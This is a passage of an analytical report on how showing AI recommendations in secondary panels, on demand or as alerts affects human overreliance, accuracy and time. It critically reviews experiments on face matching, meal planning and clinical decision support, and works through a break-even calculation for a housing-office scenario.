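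In this experiment, forcing people to think reduced overreliance from 64 percent to 48 percent when they were finding the carbohydrate source. This is the result usually cited, but finding the source is only the first half of the decision. For the whole replacement, overreliance fell from 30 percent to 26 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. Much of the harm from wrong advice also remained. On questions the AI got wrong, people without it found the source 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people in the forcing designs.

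Overall accuracy didn't improve either. People using the forcing designs did better when the AI was wrong but about the same overall, so they probably did somewhat worse when it was right. Judging by the averages in the table, they found the source in roughly 67 percent of the questions where the AI was right, compared with 72 percent when the advice was always shown.

The bigger difficulty for a secondary panel is that the 48 percent pools three designs, and only one of them hides the advice behind a button. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, but that is weak evidence that they work equally well. The five designs with an AI together produced 663 answers to questions where the AI was wrong, or about 130 per design, and a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference. The button may have had a large effect, or nearly all of the combined effect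 may have come from the other two designs.

The measure can also overstate reliance when the advice is hidden. Buçinca and colleagues counted overreliance whenever a person's answer matched the AI's wrong one. Someone who never clicked the button to see the advice but happened to choose the same wrong ingredient would count as having relied on it.

They also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the higher-scoring half, forcing cut overreliance on the carbohydrate source from 77 percent to 57 percent. In the other half, it fell from 50 percent to 37 percent, which wasn't a significant change. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly increased correct whole replacements only among the high scorers, from 2 percent to 11 percent. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing may widen the gap between people who already do well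 at such tasks and people who don't.

That worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A result that is significant in one half and not in the other doesn't show that the halves differ, and the low scorers did get significantly better at finding the source when the AI was wrong (26 percent, up from 9 percent). They also overrelied less to begin with, but this was hardly a sign of independence, since they more often made a different mistake from the AI's. The high scorers, who gained most from forcing, gave these designs lower ratings for trust and preference than always-shown advice, while the low scorers' ratings hardly differed.

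### On-demand advice tested by itself

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the pooled figures can't show the effect of on-demand advice, and they tested it separately. In their Experiment 1a, 80 people living in Germany judged 160 pairs of faces, again deciding whether each pair showed the same person. For half of the pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the faces. For the other half, participants saw only the faces but could press a key to get the verdict. Every participant did both halves, and two versions of the experiment swapped which pairs appeared with the verdict already shown. The verdicts came from a real face-recognition model, which was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

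People asked for the verdict in 26.5 percent of the on-demand trials. Their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements.

That average combines two small differences in opposite directions. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse with on-demand advice. Their odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were 0.87 times as high, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.049). In the fitted model, accuracy for a typical person and pair of faces fell from about 95.6 percent to 94.9 percent. When the AI was wrong, people did better with on-demand advice, at about 77 percent correct compared with 70 percent in the same model. This difference wasn't significant, and Kokje and colleagues suspect that they had too few wrong verdicts to detect it, since each person saw only six under each arrangement.

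Taken at face value, the two estimates roughly cancel out. Of 1,000 pairs, the AI would be right in about 925, where hiding its verdict would cause about six extra mistakes, and wrong in about 75, where hiding it would prevent about five. With a less accurate model, the same two effects could favour hiding the verdict.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the kind of mistake changes. This happened in Benk and Miller's experiment, where people needed less evidence to say yes. The change matters at a border because admitting an impostor is worse than delaying an honest traveller.

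Kokje and colleagues write that all their delayed arrangements make people engage with the task before they see the advice. But on-demand advice allows this without requiring it, because people could press the key for advice as soon as the faces appeared.

### Who asks, and when

In Experiment 1a, people followed the AI's verdict more often when they had asked for it in the on-demand trials than when it was always there. When the AI was right, they did best on the on-demand pairs where they had asked and worst on those where they hadn't. When it was wrong, they did best on the on-demand pairs where they hadn't asked.

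People chose when to ask for the AI's advice, and Kokje and colleagues think that they mostly did so when they were unsure. The pairs of faces someone asked about were therefore probably harder for her than the pairs she didn't ask about. Because of this selection problem, comparing the two mixes the effect of the advice with the difficulty of the faces, so the comparison can't show on its own that asking helps when the AI is right or hurts when it is wrong.

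Comparing accuracy with and without advice can be badly misleading when people choose when to ask for it. For example, an officer might check 100 pairs of photographs, of which 80 are easy for her and 20 are hard. Without help, she would get 95 percent of the easy pairs and 60 percent of the hard ones right. She asks the AI only about the hard pairs, and its advice raises her accuracy on them to 80 percent. Her manager then sees in the log that she is right 80 percent of the time when she asks and 95 percent of the time when she doesn't. The advice looks harmful, even though it helped her get four more pairs right.

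The same reasoning applies to the pairs that the AI got wrong. An officer who doesn't ask to see the verdict on a pair is probably confident about it, and she would have judged many such pairs correctly even with a wrong verdict in front of her. So her good record on those pairs doesn't prove that hiding the verdict protected her.

Kokje and colleagues' statistical model accounts for some pairs being harder for everybody, but not for a pair being hard for one particular person, perhaps because the man in it looks like her cousin. It is safer to compare all the on-demand trials with all the always-shown trials, whether or not the participant asked for the recommendation, and that comparison found no overall difference. Drug trials often use the same approach, counting everyone who was prescribed the drug whether or not they took it.

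Experiment 1b shows that the reason for asking depends on what the button reveals. All 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict. For half of the pairs they also saw a similarity rating, the model's estimate, as a percentage, of how alike the two faces were. For the other half they had to ask for the rating. They asked in only 12.6 percent of trials, but more often when the verdict was wrong (19.9 percent) than when it was right (12.0 percent), so their doubts had some basis.

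People who asked for a rating were then less likely to follow the verdict, the reverse of what happened in Experiment 1a. They also made more mistakes on those pairs, mainly where the verdict was right. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked for a verdict when they were undecided and for a rating when they already distrusted the verdict. If so, the rating may have done no harm and only failed to reduce their distrust.

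In their abstract, Kokje and colleagues credit on-demand ratings with reducing overreliance, a stronger claim than Experiment 1b supports. Showing the ratings on demand rather than always had no significant effect on accuracy, including when the verdict was wrong. The claim rests on trials where people chose to ask for the ratings, and those trials are subject to selection effects. Kokje and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Papenkordt in which people who asked for explanations relied on the AI more. They rejected less of its correct advice but accepted as much of its wrong advice as before. The contrast may come from the material, since Papenkordt's task was classifying objects and the explanations included text, or from who asked and why.

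In the housing office, therefore, a closed strip protects a worker's judgement mostly when she already trusts her own judgement, because she then leaves the strip closed and the 600 can't influence her. In doubtful cases she opens it, and if she behaves like the people in Experiment 1a, she follows the recommendation at least as readily as if it had been on the screen all along, so a wrong one would still affect her decision.

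Software could instead control when the recommendation appears. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) describes a system that gives advice only when it predicts that the advice will help. People made better decisions with this system than with advice given on a fixed pattern. Such a system can in principle give advice when someone is confidently wrong, which is when they are least likely to open a panel.

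### Second opinions on request

A button can also hide an opinion that contradicts the AI's. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), the AI's recommendation stayed visible, and people could request another person's opinion. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the AI was right on 15 of the 20. The second opinions came from workers who had judged the same reviews earlier without the AI.

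In Lu and colleagues' first two experiments, the second opinion was always on the screen next to the AI's. This reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance. In the second experiment, it made little difference whether people thought the opinion came from a person or from another AI model. They noticed that much of the problem came from second opinions on reviews where the AI was right, since a disagreeing opinion there can only mislead. They hoped people would mostly ask for a second opinion when the AI was wrong.

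The third experiment, with 336 people, showed the second opinion only to those who pressed a "Request" button. One group could consult workers who usually agreed with the AI, another could consult workers who usually disagreed with it, and a control group had no button. Only 34.0 percent of the first group and 38.8 percent of the second pressed the button even once in 20 reviews. Those who did pressed it slightly more often when the AI was wrong. In the first group, they requested an opinion on 51 percent of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47 percent of those that it got right. The difference over both groups wasn't significant (p = 0.086).

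Across all participants, the button increased underreliance and had no significant effect on overreliance or accuracy. Lu and colleagues then looked only at people who had asked at least once. These people had less education and programming experience than those who never asked, so comparing them with the whole control group would have been unfair. Instead, the researchers paired each of them with a similar person from the control group, using a score based on age, education, programming knowledge and other questionnaire answers.

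Matching produced 31 pairs in the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Overreliance was 47 percent among the people who had asked for a second opinion and 61 percent among their matches, and underreliance didn't rise significantly. In the group whose second opinions usually disagreed, overreliance also fell, but underreliance rose. Lu and colleagues take the result from the 31 pairs as a sign that second opinions on request can reduce overreliance without the usual rise in underreliance.

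But when everyone was counted, underreliance was significantly higher in the group with agreeable second opinions than in the control group. If it didn't rise among the people who asked for a second opinion, the increase should have come largely from people who never pressed the button, even though they saw the same recommendations as the control group. The offer alone may have made them doubt the AI, or 31 pairs may have been too few to reveal an increase among those who asked. The matching may also have missed something, because it could only balance what the questionnaire measured, which didn't include people's reasons for wanting a second opinion.

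These findings concern the visibility of the second opinion. The AI's recommendation stayed in view, so the experiment doesn't test a panel that hides the recommendation. It does show how much an average can depend on the minority of users who click a button.

### Is the remedy too simple?

Some researchers find this line of work a little disappointing. In April 2022, Jessica, who writes for a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, responded to such studies by asking, "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" She suggested that if a pause is enough, people weren't really deliberating in the first place, and a problem that looked hard turns out to be dull. She also worried that describing the result as a small nudge with a big effect hides people's different reasons for not thinking and their different reactions to being stopped.

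She then argued against her own reaction. Getting people to stop and think may well have a large effect compared with the alternatives, and an important problem is no less important because its remedy is simple. A pause also gives researchers a baseline. The designer of an elaborate explanation or a new chart of the AI's uncertainty can take credit only if it improves decisions more than a pause alone does. A reader of the post added that such remedies "are not always so easy", because people spend much of the day on autopilot and rarely interrupt themselves. He had once driven 45 minutes to work and noticed only in the car park that he hadn't been paying attention.

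The baseline argument seems right, and it also applies to side panels. A team that fills its panel with explanations should find out whether an empty field and a short delay would have done as much. But the complaint that the remedy is trivial assumes that the remedy works, and the experiments give that assumption limited support. With Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, when the AI suggested the wrong carbohydrate source, people still chose it nearly half the time. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Kokje and colleagues found any gain in overall accuracy.

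A closed panel also interrupts people only weakly, because they don't have to open it. Buçinca and colleagues expected on-demand advice to be a light form of forcing, on the theory that people engage more with an explanation they have requested.

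## How often do people look at advice placed at the side?

In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people pressed a key to see the AI's verdict in about a quarter of the trials that offered it on demand. They had no other work to do, and they knew the key was there. A housing worker with a crowded screen and 40 files to finish may open a panel less often, or forget that it exists.

Most of the evidence from real workplaces comes from hospitals, where software shows clinicians warnings and reminders. Researchers have mainly compared an interruptive alert with a non-interruptive display, or a non-interruptive display with nothing, so their results concern interruption and visibility more than position. Many of the displays also follow fixed rules instead of using AI. They often prompt the clinician to do something extra, whereas the 600 in the housing office is an answer to a question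 the worker has to settle anyway.

### A suicide-risk warning in neurology clinics

The clearest comparison comes from *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all the clinics asked every patient about it. When a patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days from the patient's diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics. If the estimate was 2 percent or higher, the software randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. It did this for 596 of 7,732 visits over six months.

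In one group of visits, the clinician got a pop-up window, plus an icon in the panel that summarises the patient's details. The icon stayed after the clinician dismissed the pop-up. In the other group, the clinician got only the icon, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and could open the same window by hovering over it. In both groups, the clinician could use the window to record a decision to assess the patient, with a standard questionnaire or in some other way.

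| Outcome | Pop-up and icon (289 visits) | Icon alone (307 visits) | Same clinics a year earlier (832 visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician recorded a decision to assess | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | n/a |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Walsh and colleagues describe the first row as an 18-fold higher rate of decisions to screen, but 18 is the odds ratio. The rate was only about 11 times higher, at 42 percent with the pop-up and 4 percent with the icon alone. With the pop-up, clinicians decided to assess the patient in 121 visits and didn't in 168 (odds of 0.720). With the icon alone, the numbers were 12 and 295 (odds of 0.0407). The odds ratio is therefore 17.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.4 to 48.8.

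The gap is smaller again for assessments that clinicians documented in their notes, but at about six to one it is still large for two displays with the same message. Clinicians who chose to assess a patient after a pop-up documented an assessment in 63 of 121 visits, compared with 11 of 12 when they had only the icon. Some may have agreed to an assessment to get past the pop-up, and others may have asked the patient and not written it down.

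### Acting on the icon and reading it

The 4 percent doesn't show how often clinicians consulted the advice, because the researchers counted what clinicians did in the window, not whether they read the icon. The icon's text gave the main message, so a neurologist could read it, decide that the patient was in no danger, and carry on without hovering. She could also ask the patient about suicide without touching the software. Clinicians must have noticed the icon in the 12 visits where they acted on it, but the trial can't show how many more times they saw it.

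The icon probably did not reduce documented assessments, although its rate in the last column of the table is half the previous year's. Walsh and colleagues give the same totals, 63 and 11, for documented assessments in all visits and for those in visits with a recorded decision to assess. So either no clinician documented an assessment without first recording a decision in the window, or the totals leave out assessments documented that way. The first is unlikely, because at the previous year's rate about 23 of the 295 icon visits without a recorded decision would have included an assessment anyway.

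If the totals leave out such assessments, the 4 percent and the pop-up's 22 percent are both too low to compare with the earlier 8 percent. The comparison is also weak because nobody randomised patients between the two years, and because the researchers read the trial's notes by hand but searched the earlier notes for set phrases.

The software also randomised visits rather than clinicians, so the same neurologist could get a pop-up for one patient and only an icon for the next. If she came to expect a pop-up whenever the model flagged a patient, she may have paid less attention to the icon than she would have in a clinic that used only icons.

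The trial also can't show whether missing the icon hurt anyone. The average predicted risk was a little over 3 percent, which would mean around 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients in the following 30 days. The researchers found none in either group, and no recorded suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk or the hospital's records missed events that other hospitals treated. Walsh and colleagues say the trial was too small to detect a change in suicide attempts.

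A housing worker has to decide on an amount before she can close a file, which gives her a reason to look for help. The neurologists in the trial had no such reason, because they could finish a visit without thinking about suicide. Her consultation rate could therefore be much higher than their 4 percent. The trial is a closer match for a panel that raises something the person wasn't going to consider.

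### Why clinicians miss a sidebar

A small usability study in New York helps explain results like Vanderbilt's. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) asked 12 hospital clinicians to think aloud while they opened a fictional patient's chart and ordered the morning's blood tests. The patient had heart failure but was in hospital for something else, such as pneumonia or surgery. The software recommended a heart drug that the patient wasn't taking.

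Each clinician used two versions, in random order. In one, the recommendation popped up when the clinician started to order the tests. In the other, it was a link in a checklist in the sidebar, which was a normal part of the screen. Clicking the link opened the same box as the pop-up.

Seven of the 12 participants didn't quickly notice the link, and the researchers had to point it out. They were three of the five who had started with the sidebar and four of the seven who had already used the pop-up, so having just seen the same recommendation didn't seem to help people find it. One participant said that without the researchers' help, "I never would have noticed it in the first place."

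The study had only 12 participants, so the true share could be much lower or higher than seven in 12. Participants were also told to order blood tests for an invented patient, and real clinicians would have more time to come across the link. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the share.

Some users thought the link was poorly placed or got lost among too many other flagged items. Others said they put such alerts off and then forgot to go back to them. They liked being able to leave an alert until later or for a colleague, but either choice could leave it unanswered. In a hospital, several people care for the same patient over several days, so each can reasonably assume that someone else will deal with the sidebar.

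Forgetting would work differently in the housing office. The worker makes one decision per file, and the strip is useful to her only until she saves the amount. She can't put off looking at it for long, but she will miss it if she forgets to look before then.

Responses also varied with the clinician's job. A second-year resident said they went through every patient's checklist at the end of the day and would notice the link then, but might not have done so as a first-year resident busy entering orders. A first-year resident preferred the pop-up, which could go straight onto a written to-do list. Some surgical staff and people covering for colleagues thought prescribing the drug was not their job, wherever the recommendation appeared. These differences are self-reported, and the study is too small to show that senior staff look more often.

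Even when a message gets someone's attention, they may not read it. One participant said of pop-ups, "I just barely breeze right through it and just hit dismiss." Frequent interruptions cause this alert fatigue, which is the main reason hospitals try less intrusive displays.

### Quiet displays that seem to work

Not all direct comparisons of the two kinds of alert match the Vanderbilt result. Walsh and colleagues cite studies of heart-failure drugs, isolation of infectious patients and depression questionnaires as evidence that interruptive alerts tend to change behaviour more. Six years earlier, Blecker and colleagues noted that the few existing comparisons hadn't consistently favoured interruption. Several hospitals have also had good results with displays that require no response.

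*An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* (Ramaswamy, Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that appears at the side of the patient's record. The University of California, San Francisco introduced it in its operating rooms in August 2018. Common anaesthetic gases are potent greenhouse gases, and anaesthetists waste them when they set the flow of carrier gas higher than the patient needs. The software checks the flow every minute and shows a coloured message if it has been above a threshold for five minutes in a row. The anaesthetist can ignore the message or snooze it for ten minutes.

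After the launch, the hospital used less anaesthetic per hour of anaesthesia, adjusted for depth. The alert may not have caused the whole drop, because the launch came with lectures about why low flows are safe and better for the climate. In February 2021, the hospital lowered the alert's threshold from 1 litre a minute to 0.7, and use of sevoflurane, one of the gases, fell again. This second drop is stronger evidence that the alert had an effect, because the lectures had been going on for years by then, though staff may also have heard about the new threshold in other ways.

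This alert has several advantages over the Vanderbilt icon. It is coloured and appears in response to what the anaesthetist is doing at that moment. She can fix the problem by turning down the flow, whereas the neurologist had to start a difficult conversation about something that usually wasn't the reason for the visit. But that extra effort can't fully explain the Vanderbilt result, because clinicians who got the pop-up faced the same conversation and agreed to it ten times as often.

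The San Francisco team didn't test a pop-up, which they worried could appear during an emergency. A pop-up might have reduced gas use more, or it might have annoyed staff into ignoring it. Their results suggest that a message at the side can change routine behaviour when people can see it without looking for it. Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their alert with one that a clinician would have to scroll to find.

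Other quiet displays put advice in the main work area instead of at the side. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) studied a hospital in Seoul whose record system gives drug warnings without pop-ups. A warning appears directly under the prescription while the doctor is typing it, and disappears if she revises the order as recommended. Over 18 months, 993 doctors got about 2.7 million warnings and left the order unchanged after 61.9 percent of them.

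Cha and colleagues call that a low rate, but it is well within the range of 49 to 94 percent that earlier studies reported. The data also don't distinguish doctors who read a warning and disagreed from those who never read it, and doctors might have had good reasons to keep many of the orders. After about a year, doctors began to disregard the warnings more often, and in the last six months the rate was 4.9 percentage points higher on average than in the first twelve. It rose more among doctors who got more warnings. People can apparently stop paying attention to a quiet display too, so a team that measures how often people open a new panel in its first month may get an unusually high figure.

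The largest trial of a quiet AI display, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), randomised 74 hospital wards and intensive care units to test a warning that a patient may be about to get worse. The warning comes from a model that infers how worried nurses are from patterns in what they record. In half of the units, staff saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name and could double-click it for details. The other half had no icon.

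The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 35.6 percent lower in units with the icon, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9 percent more common. Both results would make sense if staff noticed deteriorating patients earlier and acted, but more transfers could also mean more false alarms.

The icon was on the patient list, the first screen staff see when they log in. Its colour gave the recommendation and was always visible, and staff could open the details if they wanted them. So the trial shows that a display can be useful without interrupting people, but it offers little support for hiding the colour in a panel. A red icon on the login screen would also influence a doctor before she had examined the patient, which Yocco wants to avoid.

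### Drug warnings at the bottom of the screen

The nearest thing to an eye-tracking test of position used drug warnings instead of AI recommendations. *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians' Prescription* (Wipfli, Ehrler and colleagues, 2016) compared two layouts of a prescribing system in Geneva. In the classic layout, warnings about a prescription appeared next to it, and other alerts appeared at the left or top of the screen. In the new layout, all the warnings were in a table at the bottom. The researchers hoped doctors would interrupt themselves less and deal with the warnings when they were ready.

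Twenty-two physicians and medical students worked through fictional cases with both layouts while a device tracked their eyes. The comparison of their behaviour covers 21 of them.

| Average | Classic layout | Table at the bottom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings opened | 7.10 | 4.35 | 0.001 |
| Warnings rejected | 0.67 | 1.86 | 0.01 |
| Time spent looking at warnings | 120 seconds | 71 seconds | 0.001 |
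| Time to finish a case | 146 seconds | 117 seconds | 0.045 |
| Prescriptions corrected | 2.90 | 2.33 | 0.47 |

When warnings were in the table, people opened fewer of them, spent about 40 percent less time looking at them, and finished faster. This seems to be direct evidence that moving advice away from the decision makes people look at it less.

But the layouts differed in more than position. In the classic layout, a doctor had to open a warning before she could reject it. In the table, each warning had its own reject button, so she could reject it without opening it. This probably explains some of the fall in warnings opened and much of the rise in rejections. The researchers also counted time spent on pop-up windows as time looking at warnings in the classic layout, which would have raised that total. Position may well have contributed, but the trial can't show how much.

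The doctors corrected about the same number of prescriptions with either layout. If so, the table saved time without making them less responsive to warnings. With only 21 participants, though, the trial could easily have missed a real difference, and Wipfli and colleagues didn't check whether the corrections were medically right. Participants were also less satisfied with the table, rating it 4.37 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.32 for the classic layout.

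### Records of how often people ask AI for help

Few publications report how often people open AI panels. Hospitals that report how often staff use an on-request AI tool mostly count users, conversations or visits. A count of conversations is hard to interpret without knowing how many times someone could have started one.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot in which 28 senior physicians could use a language model from within patients' records. Eighteen reportedly used it daily, 5 stopped after trying it, and the system logged 482 conversations. Active physicians averaged 2.32 conversations a day. At that rate, 482 conversations amount to about 208 days of use, or fewer than 12 for each of the 18, so "daily" can't mean every day of the month. These physicians had enrolled in a pilot and had a training session, so they were probably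 more interested in the tool than most of their colleagues. The counts also don't measure the share of patients for whom they consulted it.

A figure closer to a consultation rate comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Penda introduced in February 2024. During a visit, a clinician could click a button, choose what she wanted feedback on, and get comments from a language model. Clinicians used the tool in about 60 percent of visits, far above the 4 percent at Vanderbilt, perhaps because it commented on work they were already doing and because Penda had been using computerised reminders for years.

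Penda still thought 60 percent was too low. Korom and colleagues attribute this to the button, because clinicians had to break off from the patient to ask for feedback. In January 2025, Penda replaced it with software that checks each visit in the background. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks moderate concerns that the clinician can choose to view. Serious concerns trigger a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The yellow bell is most like a closed panel, although the clinician can already see from its colour that the AI has flagged a concern.

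Penda first ran the checks when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The team moved the checks to the moment when the clinician finishes typing in a field. Opening a panel late lets people form their own judgement first, but they may be reluctant to change it once they have told someone else.

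Even mandatory pop-ups didn't get much response at first. At Penda, clinicians with the tool initially ended 35 to 40 percent of visits with a red warning unresolved, about the same as colleagues for whom the software ran invisibly. Penda then fixed delays in the software, had respected colleagues coach clinicians each week, and told them how their rates compared with everyone else's. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40 percent among those without it.

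So how much attention people pay to AI advice depends on management as well as screen design. Penda's method could also discourage independent judgement. A clinician who reads a red warning, disagrees for a good reason and keeps her plan usually gets a worse score than one who gives in. In McLaughlin and Spiess's framework, the ranking is a penalty for overruling the AI. Penda had checked the red warnings and found them generally good, so the pressure is easier to defend there than it would be with a weaker model.

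Clinicians with the new tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to physicians who reviewed the notes. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, and several of its authors work for OpenAI or Penda. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a later trial with more than 9,600 patients, which also found better decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. Neither study compared the new tool with the old button, so neither can show how much the change of design contributed.

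Korom and colleagues also describe the death of an infant whose clinician had access to the tool. The tool had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when red warnings didn't reliably appear on the screen. Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether this clinician saw the warnings.

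## What does the separation cost in time and in good advice missed?

A closed panel makes the housing worker less likely to see the AI's recommendations, so fewer wrong ones mislead her, but she also misses some correct ones. Whether she makes fewer mistakes overall depends partly on how often the AI is right.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model illustrates the trade. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Suppose that, compared with always-shown advice, the panel raises the worker's accuracy by g on files where the AI is wrong and lowers it by l on files where the AI is right. The panel improves her overall accuracy only if

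$$(1-p)\,g > p\,l, \quad \text{which means} \quad \frac{g}{l} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| AI's accuracy (p) | The gain must be more than | If the panel gains 10 points, it can lose at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 times the loss | 3.3 points |
| 0.925 | 12.3 times the loss | 0.8 points |
| 0.99 | 99 times the loss | 0.1 points |

In the last row, even a rise in her accuracy from zero to 100 percent on the files the AI got wrong would not make up for a drop of much more than one point on the others, and her overall accuracy would fall.

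Existing estimates are close to break-even. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, where p was 0.75, the gain in finding the carbohydrate source was nearly four times the loss, slightly more than the three times required to break even. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, where p was 0.925, the gain was about ten times the loss, slightly less than the 12.3 required. So it isn't surprising that overall accuracy didn't change significantly in either experiment.

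The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let $h_w$ be the harm of a mistake made when the AI is wrong, and $h_r$ the harm of one made when it is right. The panel then reduces total harm only if

$$(1-p)\,g\,h_w > p\,l\,h_r$$

Imagine 1,000 housing files and an AI that is right on 900 of them. Putting its recommendation in a secondary panel raises accuracy by 20 points on the 100 files where the AI is wrong, which prevents 20 mistakes. It lowers accuracy by 4 points on the other 900, which causes 36. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the office should keep the recommendation in view. But suppose the AI mostly goes wrong by overlooking debts, so that tenants get too little and some lose their homes. If those mistakes are three times as harmful as the others, the office should use the panel, because it prevents 60 units of harm and causes 36.

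Accounting for the harm each mistake does can also change the result from favoring the panel to opposing it. If the panel prevented 40 mistakes and caused 36, there would be fewer mistakes overall. But it would do more harm than good if the recommendations she missed were mostly warnings about imminent evictions, and missing one did twice as much harm as a mistake the panel prevented.

Average accuracy can hide such differences when serious mistakes are rare. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 files and gets 100 wrong, including 10 where it overlooks an eviction date. When the worker can see the recommendation, she corrects none of those 10. When the panel is closed, she corrects five of them but makes 30 small mistakes elsewhere. Her accuracy falls by a quarter of a percentage point, so a manager who tracks only accuracy would miss that the worst errors had halved.

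### Good advice that nobody read

Missing the AI's advice does more harm when the AI is more accurate. Suppose the worker gets 80 percent of files right alone and would follow any recommendation she saw. Leaving the strip closed raises her expected accuracy by 5 points if the AI is right 75 percent of the time, but lowers it by 19 points if the AI is right 99 percent of the time.

The actual loss is probably smaller, because she is more likely to leave the strip closed on files she finds easy. The benefit of hiding the recommendation may also grow as the AI improves, since people who have seen it give correct recommendations for months may stop checking it and accept more of its remaining mistakes. But by the break-even calculation, that benefit has to grow very quickly to offset the loss.

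*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) provides evidence about timing from an experiment in which participants made decisions about emergency medical cases presented with a voiceover. In one condition, the AI's recommendation appeared when the voiceover ended. Participants had already answered and moved on, and so missed the recommendation, in 103 of the 306 instances where it would have been correct (34 percent) and in 31 of the 102 where it would have been wrong (30 percent).

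The delay therefore hid correct and incorrect advice at about the same rate. Because three-quarters of the recommendations were correct, participants missed more than three correct ones for each incorrect one they avoided. Missing a correct recommendation did no harm if they had chosen the right answer anyway, so the delay could have caused at most 103 mistakes among those cases.

Trials of AI in colonoscopy suggest that how much is lost by doing without advice also varies a lot between clinics. The software marks possible growths on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. The trials compare doctors who have the software with doctors who don't, so they test the effect of seeing the advice, and the doctors without the software resemble people who never open a panel.

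In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, doctors using the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 59.1 percent of patients, compared with 46.6 percent without it. The improvement was significant among experts but not among less experienced doctors. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, another randomised trial, found no significant improvement overall, and experienced doctors' rates were nearly the same with the AI (44 percent) and without it (43 percent). With the AI, those doctors did find more sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer (27 percent, compared with 11 percent). So a hospital can't use one published trial to work out how much unread advice would harm its own patients.

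### Where the time goes

A panel can take up a worker's time because she has to work through the file herself, open the panel, and reconcile the two answers if they differ. Opening the panel probably takes the least time.

For example, suppose she needs two and a half minutes to check a file against a visible recommendation and four minutes to work out an amount alone. With the recommendation always in view, 40 files take her 100 minutes. With a closed strip, deciding alone takes 160 minutes. She then opens the strip on 10 files, which takes 10 seconds each, and takes another two minutes on each of the four where it disagrees with her. Her total is about 170 minutes, or 70 more than with the recommendation in view. Clicking and reading account for less than two of those extra minutes.

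She spends most of the extra time thinking through the file, which the panel is meant to encourage. She could save that time by opening the strip first and copying the 600, but then the office would have paid for a redesign without getting an independent judgement.

These numbers are invented because few studies directly compare the time taken with always-shown and on-demand advice. Benk and Miller's decision times don't provide this comparison, because none of their groups had to ask for a recommendation. Wipfli and colleagues' table of warnings saved about half a minute per case, but its position wasn't the only change.

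*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested the timing of AI advice. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation at the start (always-shown), some saw them after answering (human-first), some got no AI, and some got a mixture. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without time pressure.

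Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure were quicker when they saw the recommendation first than in the other conditions, but also overrelied on it more. They didn't see this pattern without time pressure. They also cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues that found no difference in time between seeing advice before and after a first answer. Early advice may save much time only when people are too hurried to check it.

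Without time pressure, the mixed group, who saw an early recommendation on only some puzzles, answered those puzzles faster and overrelied on the AI more than people who saw one every time. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect and found no significant sign of it under time pressure. A closed strip also makes recommendations scarce, although the worker chooses when to see them. If the effect carries over, she may check the 600 less carefully on the few files where she opens the strip.

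Opening advice is quick only if the advice is easy to find. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quotes a clinician who complained, about having to search records by hand, that "it has taken me six clicks to get one answer". If a panel also takes six clicks, any time it saves will probably come mainly from people giving up on it.

### When checking is worth the effort

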